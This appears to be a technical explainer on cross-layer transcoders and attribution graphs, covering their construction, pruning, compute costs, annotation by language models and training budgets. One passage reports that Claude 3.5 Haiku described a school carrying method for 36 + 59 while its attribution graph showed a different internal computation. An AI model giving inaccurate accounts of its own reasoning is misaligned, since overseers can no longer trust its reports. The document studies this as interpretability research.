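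In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature reads the stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Ameisen and colleagues define it as follows, with x^ℓ for the stream that the features at layer ℓ read and y^ℓ for the output of the MLP there:

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} a^k

The reconstruction ŷ^ℓ adds up what the features at layer ℓ and all earlier layers write to layer ℓ. Training covers all layers together and minimises

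Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ · a_i^ℓ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, summed over layers. In the second, W_dec,i^ℓ is all the decoder vectors of feature i at layer ℓ joined into one vector, and c is a constant chosen in advance. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature adds about λ to the loss however large its value is. Because the value is multiplied by the norm of W_dec,i^ℓ, training can't reduce the penalty by shrinking the values and enlarging the decoders to compensate.

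Merging repeated features lowers this penalty. Five strongly active features that carry one concept through five layers add about 5λ to the loss, while a single feature that writes to all five layers adds at most λ.

A CLT needs many more decoders in return. With L layers, features at the first layer need a decoder matrix for each of L layers, features at the second need L − 1, and so on down to one. The total is

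L + (L − 1) + … + 1 = L(L + 1)/2

compared with L for per-layer transcoders. For 26 layers, the number in Gemma-2-2B, that makes 351 decoder matrices against 26. The table gives the resulting sizes for a dictionary with 16,384 features per layer and a residual stream 2,304 numbers wide, as in that model.

| | Encoder matrices | Decoder matrices | Total weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders | 26 | 26 | 2.0 billion |
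| Cross-layer transcoder | 26 | 351 | 14.2 billion |

The CLT in this example is several times larger than the model it describes. Ameisen and colleagues report that CLTs need far fewer features than PLTs for the same performance, which makes up for the extra parameters in each feature. They also suggest that all features could share one linear map from each layer to each later layer instead of having separate decoders. This would reduce the number of parameters and might keep most of the CLT's benefits.

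Their own CLTs had up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained a smaller CLT on GPT-2 Small, with 49,152 features in each of 12 layers, or 589,824 in total.

A feature that writes to many layers still applies only one threshold to a weighted sum, so it cannot carry out several steps of reasoning at once. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with addition. Suppose the stream contains separate contributions from two numbers, and a feature fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its inputs for those two pairs add up to the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two are above the threshold, at least one of the others must be too, so the feature also fires for a sum of 4 or 6. No feature can therefore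 detect "the sum is 5" in one step, and the CLT needs intermediate features, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

### Running the model without its MLPs

With a trained CLT, a researcher can build a replacement model in which no MLP remains. To run it, the researcher

1. converts the tokens into starting vectors, as in the original model;
2. applies attention and normalization as usual at each layer, computing both from the current stream;
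3. passes the stream to the CLT's encoder for that layer;
4. adds up everything that the features found so far write to this layer, and adds the result to the stream in place of the MLP's output;
5. continues to the last layer and computes the logits.

This full replacement model runs on any prompt and uses no saved values from the original model. Its errors compound because the encoders were trained on the original model's stream, but here they read a stream that already contains the errors of earlier layers. The best CLT for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts.

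An accurate reconstruction at each layer therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate model overall. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses "reconstruction" for how closely a transcoder approximates the MLP's output, and "replacement" for how closely the whole modified model approximates the original. According to the paper, earlier researchers preferred transcoders to SAEs on MLP outputs partly because transcoders did better on replacement at a similar reconstruction error.

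### Fitting the replacement to one prompt

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct these errors and build what they call a local replacement model. The construction has four steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and save its attention patterns, the scaling factors used in normalization, the residual stream and every MLP output y^ℓ.
2. Pass the saved stream at each layer through the CLT to get the reconstruction ŷ^ℓ.
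3. Compute the error ε^ℓ = y^ℓ − ŷ^ℓ for each layer and token.
4. Build a model that uses the saved attention patterns and scaling factors as constants, and that adds ŷ^ℓ + ε^ℓ to the stream where the original adds the MLP output.

If an MLP's output were the single number 5 and the CLT rebuilt it as 4.2, the local model would add a constant 0.8 at that point.

On its own prompt, the local model matches the original exactly. Both start with the same token vectors. If the stream going into a layer is the same in both, attention produces the same output, because the local model uses the saved patterns and scaling factors. The CLT then reads the same stream as in step 2 and computes the same ŷ^ℓ. Adding ε^ℓ gives y^ℓ, so the stream going into the next layer is also the same. This holds for every layer, so the logits are identical. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes a version of this construction for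 an image-generating diffusion model, which matches the original up to rounding error.

The exact match is not evidence that the CLT is good, because a CLT whose features never fired would also give an exact match, with the error terms supplying the entire MLP outputs. A better CLT leaves less of each output to the error terms, which are not explained within the local model.

The construction is useful because it makes interactions between features linear. With the MLPs removed and the attention patterns and scaling factors held constant, the only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold on each feature. As long as the same features stay active, the input to each one is a sum of contributions from earlier features, token vectors and error terms. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and may diverge from it further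 away. Changing a feature in the local model leaves the attention patterns, scaling factors and error terms fixed, although the same change could alter all of them in the original model.

Barez and colleagues point out that the resulting circuits describe what the model computes given its attention patterns, without analysing the patterns themselves. This omission matters most when the answer depends on which tokens the model attended to.

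### Shorter paths through the graph

For a single prompt, the local model's connections form an attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. A person has to interpret every feature on the path from prompt to output, so longer paths take more work.

Ameisen and colleagues measured this as the average path length, weighted by each path's influence on the output. For one prompt that asks for an analogy between capitals and countries, the average was 2.3 with a CLT and 3.7 with PLTs. The CLT and the set of PLTs each had 10 million features in total and described the same 18-layer model. A path from a token through one feature to the output has length 2, so the average path passes through 1.3 features in the CLT graph and 2.7 in the PLT graph.

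Much of the difference comes from repeated features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph has a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT replaces them with layer 1 features that write directly to later layers. Shorter chains are also less likely to break. If one layer's transcoder has no Copenhagen feature, a researcher following the chain backwards cannot trace it past that layer.

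Merging can also hide interactions between concepts. In the PLT graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two concepts then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph shows none of this, so its shorter path may not be faithful to the original model.

### Connections that hold for every prompt

A researcher has to compute a new attribution graph for each prompt, but the factor dᵢ·eⱼ is the same for all prompts. In principle, a researcher could tabulate this factor for every pair of features and use the table to answer general questions, such as which features can ever activate a feature for harmful requests. This would extend amortization from the dictionary to the connections, because researchers could interpret each connection once and reuse the result on every prompt.

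For a CLT, the global weight from feature s to feature t is

V_st = (sum of the decoder vectors of s for layers from s up to the one before t) · (encoder vector of t)

On a given prompt, V_st multiplied by the value of s gives the direct effect of s on t at the same token. This excludes effects through other features and effects through attention, which also depend on the attention patterns.

Interference between overlapping features is a more serious problem, and it gives almost every pair a nonzero global weight. Even a large weight has no effect on the model's output if the two features never fire together.

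In 2,304 dimensions, the dot product of two random unit vectors is typically about 0.02 in magnitude. But if a feature is compared with ten million others, roughly 600 of them would have a dot product above 0.08 by chance alone. If the real connections are of similar size, the researcher can't pick them out from a list of the largest weights.

Ameisen and colleagues saw this in practice. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest connections led to features that were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games. They also checked the connections of 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant share connected features that never fired together in that sample. Some of those pairs may fire together on rare text that the sample missed, so the result suggests interference but doesn't prove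 it.

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) regard interference as a central obstacle to understanding circuits across all prompts. They write that their team studied attribution graphs of single prompts mainly to avoid interference.

Researchers can reduce interference by looking only at features that matter for a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues gave their models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the features active on at least ten. In the 18-layer model, 2,931 features remained, and most of the connections between them made sense. For example, features for particular pairs of final digits fed into features for the final digit of the sum. The approach works well for addition because a researcher can list every case, which is impossible for most uses of language.

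Another way is to adjust each weight by how often the two features fire together:

adjusted weight = V_st × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

Here a_s and a_t are the values of the features and E is the average over a large sample of text. Pairs of features that never fire together get a weight of zero. For the game-name feature, this removed many unrelated connections and kept sensible ones, such as the one with a feature for ultimate frisbee. But some pairs with extremely small global weights ranked at the top because they often fire together, so the adjusted weight partly measures correlation. It also misses inhibition, because if one feature reliably switches another off, the two never fire together and their adjusted weight is zero.

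Sparsely connected transcoders aim to solve the problem during training. Along with the dictionaries, the researcher trains a mask that turns each connection on or off for all prompts, with a penalty on the number left on. Inhibitory connections can stay on because the mask doesn't require the two features to fire together. In early tests on a six-layer Pythia model with 70 million parameters, some features and connections were readable, and the median feature had about 100 connections. However, many features died, and reconstruction was poor even with every connection turned on. The mask also needs an entry for every pair of features it connects, so doubling the size of the dictionaries quadruples the memory the mask needs.

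## Attribution graphs and the cost of one query

Because of interference, researchers usually compute a separate attribution graph for each prompt. The q in F/N + q is the work each graph takes, including the time a person needs to understand it.

### From a prompt to a set of nodes

Fitting the local replacement model to the prompt already gives the active features and the error terms. Ameisen and colleagues then build a graph with four kinds of node:

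- a feature active at a particular token, so a feature active at three tokens has three nodes;
- the starting vector of each token in the prompt;
- an error node for each layer and token, which holds the error term there;
- an output node for each possible next token under study.

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source library that builds these graphs for openly available models. By default, it makes output nodes for the ten most likely next tokens, or for fewer if a smaller set covers 95% of the probability. A researcher can also start from the difference between two logits, for example to study why the model predicted "Mary" rather than "John".

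### One backward pass per node

An edge gives the direct effect of one node on another, leaving out effects that pass through other features. For a source feature s and a target feature t,

edge from s to t = a_s × w_st

where a_s is the value of s on this prompt. The virtual weight w_st is the amount that each unit of s adds to the pre-activation of t, which is the input to t before its threshold. The part of w_st that doesn't involve attention is the global weight V_st from the previous section. The rest comes from routes through attention heads.

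Listing every route from s to t would take far too long, but a single backward pass adds them all up. For one target feature, it works as follows:

1. Start with the target's encoder vector, at the layer and token where the target reads the stream. This vector gives the rate at which the target's pre-activation changes with each entry of the stream.
2. Go back one layer. The residual stream carries the vector unchanged to the same token. Each attention head also carries a transformed copy to every token it drew on, multiplied by the saved attention weight and scaling factor. Add up what arrives at each token.
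3. Pass nothing back through the MLP, because the CLT's features have taken its place.
4. Repeat down to the first layer, which leaves one vector for every layer and token.
5. For each earlier active feature, take the dot product of its decoder vectors with the vectors at the layers they write to, add up the results, and multiply by the feature's value.

No gradient flows through any nonlinear operation. Edges for token and error nodes are computed in the same way, with the token or error vector in place of the decoder vector. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the CLT does not model what produced the errors.

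Each target needs its own pass, which gives all the edges into that target. The edge weights are exact for the local replacement model, whereas attribution patching only approximates effects in the original model.

Suppose a target feature C has three inputs:

| Source | Value | Virtual weight | Edge | Share of absolute total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 71% |
| Feature B | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 12% |
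| Error node | | | 0.3 | 18% |

The edges add up to 1.2 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.3, which is C's pre-activation. If C's threshold is below 1.3, C is active with that value. The last column ignores the signs and divides each edge by 1.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.7. (The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding.)

### Influence through longer paths

A feature can matter to the output without a direct edge to it. To measure this, Ameisen and colleagues put the shares into a matrix M, with a row for each target and a column for each source. M contains the influence along paths of one step, M² the influence along paths of two steps, and so on. The total is

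M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The series ends after finitely many terms because edges only run from earlier layers to later ones, so no path can go round in a circle. Computing one inverse is quicker than adding up the powers.

To continue the example, suppose that C supplies 80% of the input to an output node and feature A supplies the other 20% directly. The influence of A is then

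0.20 + 0.80 × 0.71 = 0.76

B has an influence of 0.80 × 0.12 = 0.096, and the error node has 0.14. If there are several output nodes, the score is an average weighted by their probabilities.

Taking absolute values discards the sign of each edge, so although B inhibits C, it gets a positive influence score. Two large inputs that cancel out would both score highly even though together they change nothing. A high score therefore means that a node is involved in the computation, but the researcher has to check the original edges to see whether it raised or lowered the output.

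The full graph is too large to read, since even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune it in two steps. They first rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones that together account for about 80% of the total influence. They then score each remaining edge by multiplying its share by the influence of its target, and keep the top edges that together account for about 98% of the total score. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges.

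The thresholds were chosen by hand. For one prompt about an acronym, a node threshold of 95% left 236 nodes, the default of 80% left 55, and 70% left 27. The smaller graphs are easier to read, but completeness, a score for how much of the important nodes' input the graph accounts for, fell from 0.87 at 95% to 0.70 at 80% and 0.58 at 70%.

### How much computation a graph takes

According to Ameisen and colleagues, the cost of a graph grows linearly with the number of active features, and backward passes account for most of it. They put the number of active features at around a hundred per token. For a model with 2.6 billion parameters, the size of Gemma-2-2B, and a prompt of 50 tokens, a rough calculation gives:

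- 50 × 100 = 5,000 active features, each needing a backward pass;
- 2 × 2.6 billion × 50 = 2.6 × 10¹¹ operations per pass, at two operations per parameter and token;
- 5,000 × 2.6 × 10¹¹ = 1.3 × 10¹⁵ operations in total.

This figure is calculated rather than measured, and under these assumptions it is an upper estimate, because the backward passes skip the MLPs, which hold much of the model's weights, and a pass that starts at an early layer goes back through only a few layers. Encoding the prompt with a CLT of 2.5 million features and inverting the influence matrix add about 0.1%.

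In their estimates of training costs, Ameisen and colleagues assume that an H100, a data-centre GPU, performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. At that rate, the graph would take 2.6 seconds. The calculation ignores overheads such as loading decoders into memory. The team limited its evaluation of graphs to 260 prompts because of the expense.

Attribution patching takes far less compute than building an attribution graph, but it only estimates each component's effect on the output. The graph also gives the effect of every feature on every other feature, which a researcher needs to follow a chain of steps.

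Direct experiments on the same features would need no more passes. Hanna and colleagues point out that earlier work switched off each active feature in turn, which takes one forward pass per feature. The dictionary saves computation mainly by reducing the number of units to test. On a 50-token prompt, GPT-2 XL's 307,000 neurons form about 15 million neuron-token pairs, compared with 5,000 active features in this example.

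### Long prompts and small GPUs

Longer prompts require more computation because there are more active features and each pass covers more tokens. With 500 tokens instead of 50, the estimate rises a hundredfold to 1.3 × 10¹⁷ operations, or more than four minutes on the same GPU. The matrix of edges between 50,000 features would have 2.5 billion entries and take up 10 gigabytes at four bytes each.

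Ameisen and colleagues therefore build graphs for long prompts adaptively:

1. Compute the edges into the output nodes.
2. Estimate the influence of every node found so far, treating those without computed inputs as if they were error nodes.
3. Run backward passes for the most influential of these.
4. Update the estimates and repeat until the graph has a chosen number of explored nodes.

This method uses the passes on the parts of the graph that most influence the output, but it could miss a feature that acts through many weak intermediate features, none of which ranks high enough to get its own pass.

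The open library *circuit-tracer* has a similar limit. According to its PyPI page for version 0.5.0, it allows at most 7,500 feature nodes by default and runs backward passes in batches of 256. The example's 5,000 passes would fit into 20 batches. On the 500-token prompt, the limit would cut the estimate to about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations but cover only 15% of the active features.

Transcoders can be so large that memory is often a tighter constraint than speed. The library keeps their decoders on disk and loads them onto the GPU only when needed. Hanna and colleagues recommend at least 15 gigabytes of GPU memory for Gemma-2-2B and up to 40 for larger models. Google's free Colab service provides enough for Gemma-2-2B, and Neuronpedia users can make graphs in a web browser without their own GPU.

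At publication, the library supported models of up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion in earlier open-source work. PyPI now also lists transcoders for a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model and for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion. In their review for five organisations, Lindsey and colleagues still describe graphs for prompts of thousands of tokens as an open problem.

### The hours a person spends

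A pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and a person has to work out what they mean. Features in early layers usually respond to particular words, and features in late layers usually promote particular words, so both are fairly easy to label. Features in the middle layers are more abstract. To label one, a researcher may read the texts that activate it, check which tokens it promotes, and examine its connections in the graph.

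The researcher then groups features with similar roles into supernodes. For example, the 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this completion, so the three features go in one supernode. The differences between them might matter on a prompt about electronics.

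Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping by clustering features by their decoder vectors or their connections, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. They also found human labels more reliable than automatic ones, though they sometimes started from the automatic ones.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, estimate that reading one graph takes one to two researcher-hours. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, estimate about two hours for an experienced reader. Both cite *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*, so the estimates are not independent. An hour of reading is more than a thousand times as long as the 2.6 seconds of GPU time calculated above.

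Only part of the work of reading one attribution graph carries over to the next. A feature's label remains useful on other prompts, and Neuronpedia stores automatic descriptions for this purpose. But the supernodes and the account of how they interact are specific to a prompt, so the researcher has to work them out again for each new prompt.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues found that, given the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates the approximate size of the sum and its last digit along separate paths, then combines them.

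The path for the approximate size contains features for adding something near 57, for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, and for a sum near 92. The path for the last digit contains features for a number ending in 9, for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and for a sum ending in 5. A sum that is near 92 and ends in 5 is 95. Other features work at a precision between those of the two paths.

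The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" acts like an entry in a memorised addition table. When the team suppressed the features for the final 6, the model output 98 with high confidence. The tens digit was still right, but the last digit was that of 9 + 9.

This answer is better than most because the team could check the labels by plotting each feature's activity across all 10,000 sums. Before that, they had made several mistakes by relying on example texts. For instance, they labeled one feature "sums ending in 5" when it was for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". Similar mistakes are harder to catch in features about refusals or medical symptoms.

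The graph also contradicted the model's own explanation. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for the answer 95 in that conversation had the same kinds of features as before, with separate paths for size and last digit. Asking the model takes much less compute than producing a graph, but here the model's explanation was wrong.

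Lindsey and colleagues then found that the same addition feature was active outside arithmetic problems. It was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36, so the model needed to add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. When they replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Labelling the feature for one prompt therefore helped to explain another.

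The five-organisation review by Lindsey and colleagues compares attribution graphs to execution traces, which record what a program did on one input. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but researchers have to infer from many graphs how it adds any two numbers.

### Labels written by a language model

Patel and colleagues tried the simplest way of automating the labels and groups, which is to give descriptions of the features to another language model. They built graphs for Gemma-2-2B with per-layer transcoders and used GPT-5 mini as the annotator. GPT-5 mini

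1. describes each feature from five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses;
2. reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, together with the prompt and the model's top predictions, and proposes named supernodes;
3. assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, leaving irrelevant ones out;
4. merges equivalent supernodes, drops irrelevant ones and moves features that are in the wrong group.

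The results were compared with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In each test, a language model received a description of a supernode. In the feature test, it had to pick which one of ten feature descriptions belonged to a member of the supernode. In the text test, it had to pick the five texts out of ten that activate a member.

| Grouping | Feature test | Text test |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% |
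| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The feature test favours the automatic method, which groups features by the same kind of description that the test uses, while people may also group them by their connections or their role in the prompt. The text test depends less on these descriptions, and the automatic and human groupings did equally well on it. Both tests measure whether a group has a coherent meaning, but a coherent group can still be the wrong one for explaining the output.

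Patel and colleagues tested automatic annotation on 100 questions they wrote, each of which should lead the model through a known intermediate step. For "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", that step is Texas. The annotations included a supernode for the intermediate step on 97 questions. The annotation method missed the relevant features on two others, and the pruned graph for the last question contained no such features. Changing the supernodes' strength also shifted the probability of the correct answer in the expected direction.

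Annotating a graph cost about $0.05 with 40 to 80 features and $0.60 with about 585. The method does not use the edges between features or the features' positions in the prompt. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to show the known structure, so it would not have produced the explanation of 36 + 59.

Birardi and Paulo use fixed rules to group features by how they behave on related prompts. For each graph, a language model writes four or five short probe prompts about the same concepts. The rules then assign each feature a role based on where it is most active across the probes. One feature was most active on the word "is" in the Dallas prompt, which suggested that it detects "is". Across the probes, it was active on "is", "the" and "as", always just before "capital", so the rules labelled it as a feature that promotes the word "capital". This method takes more runs of the model, but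 a researcher can trace every label to a specific measurement.

For the Dallas prompt, the rules placed 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes. Birardi and Paulo tested these groups by suppressing the features for another state and strengthening those for Texas, to see whether the model would answer "Austin". It did for 40 of 49 states with the rule-based groups, 38 with human groups and none with random features. Nobody had annotated graphs for the other states, so the human groups covered only the Texas side of the swap and the comparison with human work is partial.

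They designed the rules while working on state capitals. Across all pairs of states, 72.8% of swaps succeeded. The rate was 77.8% for questions about books' authors, 41.7% for companies' founders and 18.9% for painters' first names. A swap counted as successful if any of several combinations and strengths worked, so these rates are generous. The random features were judged the same way but never succeeded on more than 7.6% of swaps. The groups clearly capture something the model uses, but their quality depends heavily on the subject.

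### The cost of a useful answer

Even experts can't get an answer from many attribution graphs. Lindsey and colleagues write in the companion paper that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. They say this share is hard to quantify precisely, and it depends on their own judgement of what counts as satisfying. Their published examples are successful cases, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

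If p is the share of queries that give a useful answer, then

average cost per useful answer = (F/N + q)/p

When p is one quarter, a useful answer takes four queries on average, so it uses four times a single query's share of the training and four times the work of running that query. A dictionary that serves 1,000 queries gives about 250 useful answers. At one to two hours per graph, each useful answer takes four to eight hours of reading, if failed graphs take as long to read as successful ones.

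Recognising failed graphs early would reduce the reading time. Suppose a successful graph takes 90 minutes to read and a researcher can give up on a failed one after 15. Three failures and one success then take 2 hours and 15 minutes, compared with 6 hours if the researcher reads all four to the end. Automatic annotation could save more time, but only if its mistakes don't lower p by as much as it lowers q.

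Patel and colleagues tried to automate the choice of which graphs a person should read. They generated and annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia excerpts, and GPT-5.4 rated how interesting each one was. They read the ten graphs that remained after filtering and found two interesting. In one, the text said that a highway begins to follow "the North", and Gemma-2-2B continued with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River", which suggests that it was already planning to name a river.

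Annotating all 1,000 graphs at about $0.05 each would have cost around $50, or $25 per interesting graph, not counting the ratings or the time spent reading five graphs for each interesting one. Nobody read the other 990, so we don't know how many interesting graphs the filter missed. This kind of search suits a researcher looking for any unexpected mechanism, but it doesn't help one who needs to explain a particular output and so can't switch to a prompt with a clearer graph.

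The chance of success also varies with the type of question. Ameisen and colleagues found that graphs were of little use when the answer depended on why the model attended to a particular token, as in a multiple-choice question, or when error nodes dominated the graph. For such prompts, the chance of a useful answer is probably well below one in four, and computing more graphs of the same kind won't raise it.

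## Training cost and the number of queries that justifies it

The computation F needed for training varies enormously. Training an SAE for one layer of a small model takes about an hour on a data-centre GPU, while Google's first large suite of SAEs took about 15% as much computation as training a language model with 9 billion parameters. Training a CLT takes an amount between these two.

### The arithmetic of a cross-layer transcoder

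Ameisen and colleagues estimated the cost of CLTs for two of Google's open Gemma 2 models, assuming that an H100 runs at half its peak speed:

| Model | Features | Training tokens | Operations | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 210 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 3,844 |

The figure for the smaller model follows from the size of the CLT:

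1. Each feature has one encoder vector and one decoder vector for every layer it writes to. Over 26 layers, that averages 13.5 decoder vectors, or 14.5 vectors in all.
2. Each vector has 2,304 entries, so a feature has about 33,400 weights.
3. Two million features have about 67 billion weights.
4. Training takes about six operations per weight and token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. For a billion tokens, that makes 4.0 × 10²⁰, within about 5% of the published estimate.

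The CLT has about 26 times as many weights as Gemma-2-2B, but training it takes far less compute because it needs far less text. Google trained Gemma-2-2B on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 3.1 × 10²² operations. Training the CLT adds roughly 1.2% to that.

### A run on eight GPUs

In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) present an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). They trained a CLT for Llama-3.2-1B, a small 16-layer model from Meta, on 300 million tokens. The CLT had 65,536 features per layer, or just over a million in total. Training took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs, or 136 H100-hours.

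By the same arithmetic, this CLT has about 20 billion weights and takes about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ operations to train, which would be about 20 H100-hours at the speed Ameisen and colleagues assume. The actual run took nearly seven times as long. If a CLT for Gemma-2-2B trained equally slowly, it would need about 1,400 H100-hours rather than 210. This ratio comes from one run with one library, so it may not hold in general.

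Communication between GPUs is a likely reason. A large CLT doesn't fit on one GPU, so each GPU holds some of the features and computes their part of the reconstruction. The GPUs then add up these parts for every batch. According to Ameisen and colleagues, training a CLT takes the same number of operations per GPU as training PLTs, but the amount of data sent over the network is multiplied by the number of layers. For Gemma-2-2B, that is 26 times as much data.

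Memory also sets a minimum number of GPUs. Adam, the usual training algorithm, stores two running averages for each weight, along with the weight and its gradient. At four bytes per value, 67 billion weights need about 1.1 terabytes, which requires fourteen 80-gigabyte H100s before counting activations. A researcher with only one GPU therefore can't do this training by running it for 210 hours.

### Suites of sparse autoencoders

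For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and on a few layers of the 27B model. They used separate SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that training its suite of sparse autoencoders took over 20% of the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. A blog post accompanying the release puts the figure at about 15% of the training compute of Gemma-2-9B. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, so the suite took more than 6 × 10²², or over 160 times the estimate for a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on Gemma-2-2B.

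The total is large mainly because there are so many SAEs. One of the smallest, with 16,384 features on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, has 75 million weights. Training it on 4 billion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, or an hour on an H100. Running all of Gemma-2-2B on the same text to collect the activations takes about eleven times as many operations.

Researchers therefore save the activations and train many SAEs on them. At one location in Gemma-2-9B, activations for 8 billion tokens take up about 100 tebibytes, and the whole project stored about 20 pebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. The disks must also be fast, because training one SAE on Gemma-2-9B at full speed requires reading more than a gibibyte per second. To reduce disk reads, the team built servers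 that read each batch once and passed it to several training runs.

Training a CLT requires activations from every layer. For the Llama run, Draye and colleagues reduced the storage from about 20 terabytes to about 4 by rounding each number to eight bits and compressing the result. The rounding introduced a reconstruction error of 12.5%. If storage scales with tokens, layers and width, the CLT for Gemma-2-2B would need about 120 terabytes without compression. Regenerating the activations instead of storing them would add little computation, because running Gemma-2-2B on a billion tokens takes about 1.4% as many operations as training the CLT.

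Google's next suite, Gemma Scope 2, was much larger. It covers Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and Google DeepMind (2025) reports that producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters.

More recent suites for other models use far less text. According to Alibaba Cloud, the SAEs in Qwen-Scope, a 2026 release with 14 sets for seven Qwen models, were trained on half a billion tokens. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, released by an individual developer, has 64 SAEs, one for each layer of a 27-billion-parameter model. Each has 40,960 features and was trained on 110 million tokens of programming text. A rough calculation puts training for the whole suite, including running the model, at 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 13 H100-hours.

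That is about one-sixteenth of the estimate for a CLT on a model a tenth the size. However, the suite covers only code and doesn't describe what the MLPs compute. The developer notes that versions saved after 50 million tokens reconstructed the model's reasoning text better than the final ones. Specialised training data makes a dictionary cheaper to train, but may also limit the questions it can answer.

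### Trial runs

Researchers rarely get the settings right the first time, so they often train several dictionaries with different sparsity penalties. *DLM-Scope* (2026), a study of language models that generate text by diffusion, describes a typical setup of 36 SAEs per model, one for each combination of six layers and six sparsity levels. Someone who ends up using only one level has trained six times as many SAEs as needed.

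Training computation is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of tokens, so a trial run with a fifth of each needs one twenty-fifth as much computation as the final run. Five such trials add 20% to the final run's computation. The best settings may change with size, though. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues had to increase the sparsity penalty for larger CLTs, because otherwise the number of active features grew.

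### Descriptions for millions of features

Training produces features without descriptions. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated in July 2024 that describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000.

As in the tests by O'Neill and colleagues, a language model writes a description of each feature, and a model then checks it by judging which of five new passages activate the feature. This check takes fewer than 800 tokens of input. The older check, in which a model predicted the feature's value at every token, took about 24,000 for five passages. The results of the two checks had a correlation of 0.61.

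| Task, per million features | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Write descriptions | $160 | $3,400 |
| Check them with the new method | $125 | $2,540 |
| Check them with the old method | $4,700 | $96,000 |

At these prices, describing and checking the 2 million features of the Gemma-2-2B CLT would cost between $570 and about $11,900. If an H100 costs $3 an hour, the 210 hours of training cost $630, so describing and checking the features could cost far more than training the CLT.

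In 2026, Patel and colleagues paid $0.60 to annotate and group the 585 features in a graph, or about $1,000 per million features. Labelling features only when they appear in a graph avoids paying for features nobody looks at. At $0.05 per small graph, 7,000 graphs would cost $350. But a researcher who wants to search a dictionary for a concept, such as deception, needs descriptions of all the features in advance.

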